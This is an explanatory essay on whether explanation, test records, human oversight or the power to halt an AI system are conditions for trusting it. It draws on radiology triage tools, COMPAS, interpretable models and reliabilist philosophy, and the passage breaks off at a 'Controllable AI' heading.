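# Human oversight and the ability to halt AI systems as conditions for trustworthy AI

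## What trust, explanation, oversight and stopping mean

Human oversight of AI means that assigned people monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce harm. It is one of several proposed conditions for trusting AI systems. Others are that someone can explain the system's decisions, that it has a good test record, and that people can reliably halt it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which of these conditions trust requires and whether one can substitute for another.

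A hospital tool for brain scans illustrates the disagreement. A patient with a head injury or a suspected stroke usually gets a CT scan, which joins a queue for a radiologist to read. Bleeding inside the skull needs fast treatment, so many hospitals run software that analyses each new scan and alerts a clinician if it detects signs of a bleed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined this class of software in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Software in this class does not mark a location in the image or remove any scan from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* database, the software passes on nothing from its analysis except the alert.

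One reason to rely on a radiology AI tool would be an account of its reasoning, but these products hardly offer one. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes every FDA-cleared radiology model in clinical use as a black box, meaning that its users cannot inspect its workings. Another reason would be a person who can overrule the tool, and here the radiologist reads every scan anyway. A third would be a way to turn it off.

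The remaining answer is a test record, and the record is mixed. In *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025) identified 19 commercial tools, 13 with published studies. Sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that a tool flags, ranged from 68.2% to 99.7%. The largest study covered 58,321 scans from a national programme whose radiologists read scans remotely, and 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. Per thousand scans, the tool flagged about 20 of the 27 or so bleeds and missed 7. It also raised about 77 false alarms, so roughly four in five of its flags were wrong.

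### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is relying on a system for something that matters while accepting that it may fail. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of the system and of the people and institutions around it, that justify that trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and either can exist without the other. The paper cites Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients did not know this, so they very likely trusted her.

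Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. That would explain why a doctor can betray a patient, while a lamp that fails can only disappoint its owner. Philosophers still disagree about whether software could ever supply the extra factor, but a hospital choosing a CT tool can decide whether to rely on it without settling that question.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that nobody can discuss the trust sensibly until the contract is explicit. The large CT study supports this. The tool missed about a quarter of the bleeds, yet 99.3% of the scans it did not flag were free of bleeding, largely because 97.3% of all the scans were. It may be good enough to bring some urgent scans forward and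 still be a poor guide to which scans a radiologist can skim.

People can therefore trust a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, which leads to misuse in Jacovi and Miller's terms, or less than it warrants, which leads to disuse. A radiologist who hurries through unflagged scans trusts the CT tool too much, and the FDA lists the use of alerts as a diagnosis among the device's risks. Ignoring the flags can leave flagged scans waiting longer. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View Delay* (2021) reports that at an academic hospital, the median flagged outpatient scan waited 35 minutes for a radiologist to open it, against 326 minutes for an unflagged one. (In the emergency department, where staff open scans quickly anyway, flags made almost no difference.) The sensible aim is appropriately calibrated trust, the term *Are we measuring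 trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses for avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust.

Why people trust a system matters as well as how much they trust it. If a radiologist trusts the tool because its screens look polished, the trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. Jacovi and Miller propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. Warranted trust should rise when the system improves and fall when it gets worse.

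They distinguish two routes to warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor's reasoning looks sound, or because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. For AI, trust based on past performance is trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only to the extent that the tested cases resemble future ones. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that users should expect an unchanged model to perform worse over time as scanners, settings and patients change.

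### Explanation

An explanation is information that lets a person understand why a system produced a given output, or how it works in general. Explainability is the degree to which a system allows such explanations. Knowing why the software flagged a particular scan may be little help in understanding what kinds of scan it handles badly, and vice versa.

A saliency map explains the output for a single scan by shading the parts of the image that influenced it most. To learn how an FDA-cleared tool for detecting brain bleeds behaves in general, Fang and colleagues trained five other models to detect bleeds, ran them alongside the tool on 2,919 scans, and studied where they agreed with it. The models all agreed with the tool on large bleeds and clearly normal brains. They disagreed with one another on subtle bleeds and on things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcification or a tumour.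 A radiologist who knows this knows when to be careful, but still doesn't know why the tool flagged a particular patient.

In both cases, a second procedure computes the explanation afterwards from a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Jacovi and Miller's example is a small decision tree, a chain of questions that a person can follow from the start to the answer. Anyone who can read the tree can see how it reaches each answer and how the whole model works. An explanation computed afterwards approximates the model, and may do so badly. For example, a shaded patch over a bleed looks convincing whether or not it reflects what the network used.

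Even when a model is readable, users can trust it only if they understand its true reasoning and that reasoning matches what they already consider good reasoning. A radiologist can draw on years of training to judge a rule about bright regions in the brain, but a patient may have no basis for judging it.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Designers of automated systems often describe the human role in terms of a loop. *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must initiate it. With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself, but a person monitors it and can interrupt. In a third arrangement, often called out of the loop, no human is in a position to intervene.

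*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague image of a person "in the loop" with a causal test of whether the process would produce an output without that person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and their role is constitutive, meaning that their contribution is part of the decision itself. If the output comes by default but the person can prevent or change it, they are on the loop and their role is corrective. Baum and Laux compare the two roles to a gate and a switch. The roles can look alike on a screen. One system may act only once an operator approves, while another gives the operator a short time to veto before it acts. If the operator walks away, only the second system acts.

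Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. This makes oversight a corrective role by definition. A person who must approve every case but clicks "approve" without looking is in the loop but is not an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise insist that oversight is deliberate, with named people, training and a place in the organisation. One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its errors. Baum and Laux allow this but see a conflict in it, since someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance to judge it.

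Whether a human is in the loop depends on which process one means. With the CT tool, a radiologist is involved in every diagnosis before it leaves the department, but the alerts, which affect the order in which patients are diagnosed, go out without anyone's approval. The alerts can also do harm. The FDA notes that a false alert may delay other patients' scans, and that a missed bleed may wait too long.

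In radiology, software can report "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, which leaves no human to intervene in an individual case. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this removes the usual audits, which look for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. Baum and Laux would call this asynchronous oversight. It can correct the software's future behaviour, but it comes after the decisions about the patients in the sample. They also describe anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts. A car's emergency brake works too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but an engineer can adjust beforehand how readily it activates.

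Software can help a person oversee an AI system. Fang and colleagues intended their five extra models to monitor the commercial tool, so that the radiologist would look more closely at a scan when the models disagreed with the tool. The tool was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 scans, and all five models agreed with the wrong answer on 138 of those. The monitor therefore gave no warning for nearly a quarter of the errors. Most of these involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeds, which are also hard for a person to judge.

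### Override, pause, shutdown and withdrawal

Overriding an AI system means disregarding, changing or reversing one of its outputs while it keeps running. Stopping it means halting the system or the activity it has started. A stop can be a pause, which staff expect to lift, or a shutdown, which ends the running software. Withdrawal ends the system's use altogether. The popular term "kill switch" covers only an emergency shutdown. Overriding, pausing, shutting down and withdrawing the CT tool have quite different effects.

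| Act | Who might do it | Effect on the scan at hand | Effect on later scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The radiologist reading the scan | The radiologist's judgment replaces the tool's | None: the tool can repeat the error on the next patient |
| Pause | The clinical lead | Alerts already sent remain in place | No alerts until staff have checked the tool and switched it back on |
| Shutdown | IT staff | An analysis in progress ends without a result | No alerts until a restart, which may bring the same fault back |
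| Withdrawal | The hospital's governance committee | None, if the radiologist has already read it | The department works without the tool or buys another |

Overseers can restrict a system without stopping it entirely. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example for a tool of this kind, a governance committee limits its use to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it only for the conditions where it has gone wrong. A pause also needs rules for ending it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance, and that they retest a changed system before reactivating it if the change warrants it.

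The disruption from stopping an AI tool depends on how much work it has taken over. The CT tool runs alongside normal care, so without it the department goes back to its ordinary queue and loses some speed. Stopping other tools is more disruptive. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists, one of which outlines the arteries of the head and neck. When it failed, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. By contrast, the clinic formally decommissioned a prostate model with little disruption, because another model already did the job. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself.

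People also need to be able to tell when a system has stopped. The CT tool sends no alert when it finds no bleeding or when it is off. In the large study, it failed to process about 5% of scans. At the Mayo Clinic, two algorithms unintentionally stopped receiving images after changes elsewhere in the hospital's systems. The team noticed when its weekly counts dropped to zero. A radiologist who has come to rely on the alerts and does not know they have stopped may be worse off than one who never had the tool.

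### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if that thing is impossible without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that thing by itself. Electric power is necessary for the CT tool to work but not sufficient, since the tool also needs a usable scan. A condition that is neither can still help, as a second reader helps a radiologist who could have managed alone.

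Arguments about trustworthy AI often confuse the claim that something is necessary for justified trust with the claim that it is sufficient. If explanation is necessary, no amount of testing or supervision could justify relying on a CT tool that nobody can explain. If it is sufficient, a good enough explanation would justify relying on the tool even if no one could halt it. Likewise, if the power to stop is necessary, a tool that no one can switch off does not deserve trust, however accurate and well understood it is. If that power is sufficient, a hospital that can always switch the tool off in time needs neither an explanation nor a test record. Whether each claim holds may depend on the task, such as reordering a queue or reporting X-rays with no radiologist involved, so each claim has to specify what the system is trusted to do. For a given system and task, is either explanation or the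 power to stop the system necessary for justified trust, and is either sufficient?

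## The case that trust requires explanation

Most people who demand explanations of AI systems consider explanations necessary but not sufficient for justified trust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, made "explicability" one of four principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. *Explaining the black box* (2020) quotes the principle, which has three requirements: processes need to be transparent, organisations should openly communicate what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. The group reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

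The phrase "to the extent possible" allows for systems that nobody can explain. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases it asked for other measures, such as audits, traceable records and clear communication about the system's capabilities.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar position in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability (the system does its intended job and keeps doing it), safety, security, accountability (which NIST pairs with transparency), explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST calls only validity and reliability a necessary condition, and notes that all seven rarely apply in one setting. But it also holds that trustworthy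 AI depends on accountability, which presupposes transparency, so transparency is necessary too.

NIST uses "transparency" to mean that people can get information about a system and its outputs, such as its training data, its intended uses and who decided to deploy it. A company could publish all of this about a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. NIST treats explanations of how and why a system reached a decision as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI. It describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, which is weaker than calling them untrustworthy.

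### An argument from the meaning of trust

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021) defends the stricter claim that trust requires transparency. His example is a client who gives a broker money to invest. The client needs good reason to believe that the broker is competent, but competence alone justifies only reliance, the attitude most people have toward a barista. Trust also makes the client vulnerable, so the client needs reason to believe that the broker will act on the client's behalf.

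Suppose a client cares strongly about climate change, and their broker knows this but earns them a good return by investing in coal plants. The client can still feel betrayed despite the profit. Trust depends on how and why the broker acted as well as on the result, so a client with no insight into the broker's methods or reasons cannot judge the broker trustworthy. Von Eschenbach applies the same reasoning to AI. A system may predict disease better than any doctor, but people cannot tell whether it serves their interests without some idea of how and why it reaches its conclusions.

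Von Eschenbach asks only for the reasons behind a particular decision, not a full account of how the model works, just as patients can trust a doctor without studying medicine. He also accepts that many people could not follow even those reasons. A patient may instead trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands the explanation. The whole arrangement of people, institutions and software is then what deserves trust, and somebody in it has to understand the AI.

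The argument applies only to trust that goes beyond reliance, so it may not apply to a hospital choosing a CT tool. The broker's client could also discover the coal plants from a list of investments, without learning anything about the broker's reasoning, so the example shows only that returns are not the only result worth checking. Knowing the broker's reasons would still be useful, because a list covers only past investments and the client wants to know about future ones. Mitchell, writing in the same journal, denies that opacity alone rules out trust.

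### Four practical arguments

Other arguments for explanation start from what people need to do with an AI system, and do not require a particular theory of trust.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | A model can score well by relying on something other than what it is meant to detect. Such a model may fail when conditions change, and its score does not reveal this. | Justified trust requires knowing what the model relies on. |
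| Contestability | People harmed by a decision must be able to contest it. They cannot do so without knowing the reasons for it. | Justified trust requires that affected people can get those reasons. |
| Answerability | Somebody must be responsible for a serious decision. Responsibility includes being able to say why the decision was right. | Justified trust requires somebody who understands why the system produced its output. |
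| Oversight | An overseer has to overrule bad outputs and leave good ones alone. Someone who cannot see why the system produced an output cannot tell which it is. | Justified trust requires that the overseer can see the reasons for outputs. |

Different audiences and purposes call for different explanations. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency as transparency of something, for some audience and for some purpose. An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to someone who has been refused a loan.

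### Models that are right for the wrong reasons

In a study of pneumonia detection, a high test score depended partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from some of these hospitals, then tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals and from other hospitals. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

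The highest-scoring model was trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, the ranking scored 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals.

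The pooled model did much worse when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, where identifying the hospital could not help it. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The researchers also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score at the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

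The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, and the researchers could not identify every feature behind the differences between hospitals. Even so, the study strongly supports the premise that a model can score well for bad reasons. It gives less support to the conclusion that trust requires explanation, because a test at an outside hospital exposed the problem. A buyer who had seen only the Indiana result would have known not to expect a score of 0.931.

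However, testing a model at an outside hospital does not always work. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built like those in many COVID-19 studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, features that correlate with the disease in the data but are not signs of it. If the same shortcuts exist at the outside hospital, the model passes that test too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem is not specific to COVID-19 or to certain model designs, and that more data does not necessarily solve it.

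*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how Zech and colleagues' network picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays and referred to the equipment. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help a model at many hospitals but still mislead it about a patient who walks in with pneumonia. Someone who knows that the model uses this cue can test it on those patients.

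Explanation is therefore valuable mainly because it shows people what to test. Developers, buyers and auditors need to know what the model relies on in general, preferably before anyone uses it. The argument is not a reason to show a radiologist or a patient an explanation of each output.

### Contesting a decision

On contestability, the European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without insight into decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing, consumers cannot tell whether a decision is justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

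The information people need about a decision depends on their complaint. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Rudin points out that staff enter more than 130 factors by hand, so if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all assessments will contain at least one error. (With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.) A prisoner who sees the entries can correct a wrong one without knowing how the tool combines them.

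Discrimination is harder to detect because a single case rarely reveals it. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) want a bigger role for advocacy groups that support people facing automated decisions. They argue that these groups will be more interested in understanding a model and its limitations as a whole than in one person's result.

An accurate explanation can also make a decision contestable without making the system trustworthy, because it can reveal a bad reason. The think tank CERRE (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that lowers someone's credit score because of the browser or computer they use. That explanation may be true without justifying the decision. An applicant who learns of it has good grounds for a complaint, as the argument predicts, but less reason to trust the lender.

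Some lenders might prefer to tell an applicant only what would have changed the result, such as $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that any of several changes may reverse the same refusal, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant. This kind of explanation is also of limited use to an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair.

People can contest some decisions without knowing the reasons for them, so the contestability argument's premise that nobody can is too strong. A patient can challenge a diagnosis with a second scan, and an applicant can ask a person to decide the case afresh. Reasons matter most when no later event will show whether the decision was right. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the applicant can hardly prove the prediction wrong and has to challenge its basis instead. The contestability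 argument is strongest for such decisions, and much weaker for a system that predicts equipment failures, where predictions can be checked against what happens.

### Answering for a decision

Public authorities have to justify what they do to individuals. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that automated decision-making can satisfy the general principles of EU public law only if legislation specifies a system's capabilities in some detail beforehand and each decision comes with detailed reasoning, especially about the information and data behind it. They regard such reasoning as a precondition for any kind of human review.

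Rudin describes what can happen when nobody explains a model's output. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air quality ratings from a proprietary model made by BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad and people were reporting ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong because the model was secret. She also sees a conflict of responsibility in the sale of proprietary models, since the company profits from a risk score while a prisoner suffers if the score is wrong.

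But people can take responsibility for a system without being able to explain each output. A manufacturer can compensate customers for a faulty product before anyone has found the fault. A hospital can answer for its decision to buy a CT tool, the tests it ran and the supervision it arranged.

This kind of responsibility is not enough when an authority owes someone reasons for an individual decision. If an official refuses a disability benefit because of a model's output, telling the claimant that the model is right 95% of the time does not give a reason for the refusal. The official needs to know which facts about this claimant counted against the claim, and why they should. The answerability argument therefore requires explanation for some decisions by some institutions, and the person who must defend the decision is the one who needs to understand the explanation.

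### Knowing when to overrule

The oversight argument is the only one of the four about the overseer. Rudin's discussion of COMPAS supports it well. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine the two themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the seriousness of the crime may give it too little weight. If the model were open, judges could see what it leaves out and adjust.

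In this example the judge needs to know which factors the model uses, and these are the same for every defendant, so a short training session could cover them. An explanation of each score would help more when the model uses different factors for different people, or when the overseer wants to know whether one unusual fact has distorted the result.

Overseers can also find errors without an explanation if they can judge the case for themselves. A radiologist who sees a bleed that the software didn't flag can overrule it without knowing why it missed the bleed. The five additional models that Fang and colleagues ran alongside a CT tool could likewise warn of an error without explaining it. The argument for requiring explanation is more persuasive when the overseer cannot check an output independently, as with a prediction about what a defendant will do in two years' time. Even then, it rests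 on the assumption that overseers make better decisions when they see explanations, which needs to be tested in experiments.

### Models that people can read directly

All these uses require the explanation to be true, and Rudin's main objection to current practice is that many explanations are not. Developers often build a black box and then a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that if the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

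The second model may also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. However, race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, a result that does not depend on how COMPAS works. Rudin also shows that saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same on the same photograph. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

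Her alternative for high-stakes decisions is to use models that people can read in the first place. One method, called CORELS, searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that predict arrest within two years:

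- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

This comparison shows that the court system gains little accuracy from a secret tool with more than 130 factors. It is weaker evidence about modern AI, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it, but Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. In her earlier work on electrical failures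 in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited set of data usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy. The larger and more varied this collection of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it does not guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular task.

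Her examples mostly involve tables, where each column already means something to a person, such as age or debt. The individual pixels of an image mean little, so for images Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But only the last step is easy to read, because an ordinary deep network still computes which image parts count as similar, and a person cannot follow that computation as they could follow three rules.

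Her proposal is harder to apply to language. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* describes large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude as too complex for anyone to trace their reasoning from input to output. Available explanations only approximate what such a model does, and they become less reliable as models become more complex. A hospital that wants software to summarise free-text medical notes cannot replace a language model with a short list of rules.

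Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both rules would put pressure on companies that sell secret risk scores, but neither would ban a language model for work that no readable model can do. Anyone who considers a faithful explanation necessary for trust has to go further than Rudin and keep language models out of high-stakes decisions until somebody can explain them faithfully.

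## The case that testing or the power to stop can replace explanation

People who reject explanation as a condition of trust disagree about what should replace it. Some would trust a system that has proved reliable, even if nobody knows how it works. Others assume that any AI system can go wrong, so they want people to be able to detect failures and correct the system or shut it down. Either standard could allow a hospital to use a language model that nobody can explain.

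### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

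These cases suggest that an explanation is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant forces and materials well. Doctors know much less about the causes of many diseases, so a good trial is often better evidence than a theory. On this view, a blanket preference for explainable medical AI harms patients whenever the explainable tool is less accurate. (Rudin, as the previous section described, doubts that it usually is.)

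Supporters of explanation often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but using the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Some researchers therefore preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could change the weight given to asthma.

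Defenders of testing reply that the network predicted deaths well under normal care, and that nobody had shown it was good at anything else. They would approve each model only for the tasks it has passed tests on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and keep checking it in use. This would protect patients with asthma. But a trial that used the network to choose whom to send home might have revealed the danger only by harming some of these patients, whereas a person reading the model could spot it beforehand.

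Old test results are also less useful for AI models than for drugs. The active ingredient in aspirin stays the same after approval, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how developers can update an AI model. A trial of last year's version may then be weak evidence about this year's.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a general theory of how people can be justified in believing results that they cannot check step by step. The paper is about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could follow. Its theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

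The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives little reason to expect another. In the same way, a run of correct results is evidence that the next result will be correct only if there is reason to think the successes were not luck.

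Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the software correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they all produce the same result.
- **A history of success and failure.** Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
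- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself, because an expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer does not know that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a verification method to be able to give reasons for thinking that it works, though they admit that they do not know where the chain of such reasons ends. Durán and Pozzi see a similar problem for explanation. If a second model explains the first, people need some reason to believe the second, and a third model that explained the second would need checking too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to this kind of worry that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's understanding of what a system does.

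Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. The latest version, in Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026), groups the evidence, now called reliability indicators, into three types: technical performance, including accuracy and the handling of data; how well the system puts scientific concepts and theories into practice; and scrutiny by other people through debate, replication and independent testing. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) would also count how well a person and an AI system perform together.

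Durán gives an example of why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It had an AUC of 0.954, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had not just memorised the photos. Durán still considers it unreliable because it represented crime only as two labels, and nothing in the social or psychological study of crime supported inferring criminality from the shape of a mouth.

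Durán can reach this verdict knowing only what the developers fed into the network and what the labels meant, without explaining how it weighs facial features. Computational reliabilism therefore requires much of what NIST calls transparency, though not explanation, and a company that published only a test score would not meet its standard.

The theory leaves open how many indicators a system needs. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available dominate the assessment. Rare but terrible errors are another problem. Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer tool that usually agrees with oncologists but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a single such error can be reason enough to stop considering a system reliable, even though it hardly changes the success rate.

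*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that people should run the system again under similar conditions. If the error was random, it will probably not recur, and the system may still be reliable. If it does recur, they should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had considered whether the system could distinguish her prescriptions from theirs.

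This is sensible advice for investigating a failure, but it does little to help a patient decide beforehand whether to rely on a system. Rerunning the software will not always be informative either. Many models give the same output for the same input, so even a one-in-a-million error would recur on every rerun.

### Running the black box

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that the ability to understand a model's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run it freely is both. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function that turns inputs into outputs. Trusting a tool means expecting it to fulfil a contract, in Jacovi and Miller's sense. To make this exact, Shen specifies the kinds of input the system will receive, the tasks it must do with them, and what counts as success. Its trustworthiness for that contract is then

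P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls a piece of such evidence, together with the conclusion drawn from it, a behaviour certificate. A test on new patients or a mathematical proof about the model's design can provide one. Looking inside the model can also provide one, but only because it helps to predict what the model will do.

Shen describes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it on anything they like, and at level 3, they can also see how it works. Shen argues that people with level 2 access can judge whether a model is trustworthy without seeing how it works, because trust in a tool depends only on its behaviour, and anyone who can run a model on any data and any task can find out how it behaves.

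The claim that reading a model is not enough is based on experience with software. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones however carefully they read them. For some programs, nobody can answer certain questions without running them. Shen accepts that reading can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so running the model is necessary only for harder cases.

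Shen's argument is weak where it infers how a model will behave in use from the ability to run it on any input. A hospital can run a model as often as it likes, but it doesn't yet have scans from the patients it will see next year. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort and that success at one hospital does not guarantee success at another, as with the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues.

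Shen also concedes that looking inside a model can reveal faults with little data. Researchers found that one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the pictures. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on pictures of sauce in a jar, without collecting any. However, knowing that a model uses sensible features is much weaker evidence that it will do well.

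Most people affected by a model cannot run it. A loan applicant is usually at level 0 or 1, and has to trust the bank as well as its software. Shen wants developers to publish behaviour certificates in plain language for such people. That would help, but applicants would still rely on tests that the bank or its supplier chose.

### Controllable AI

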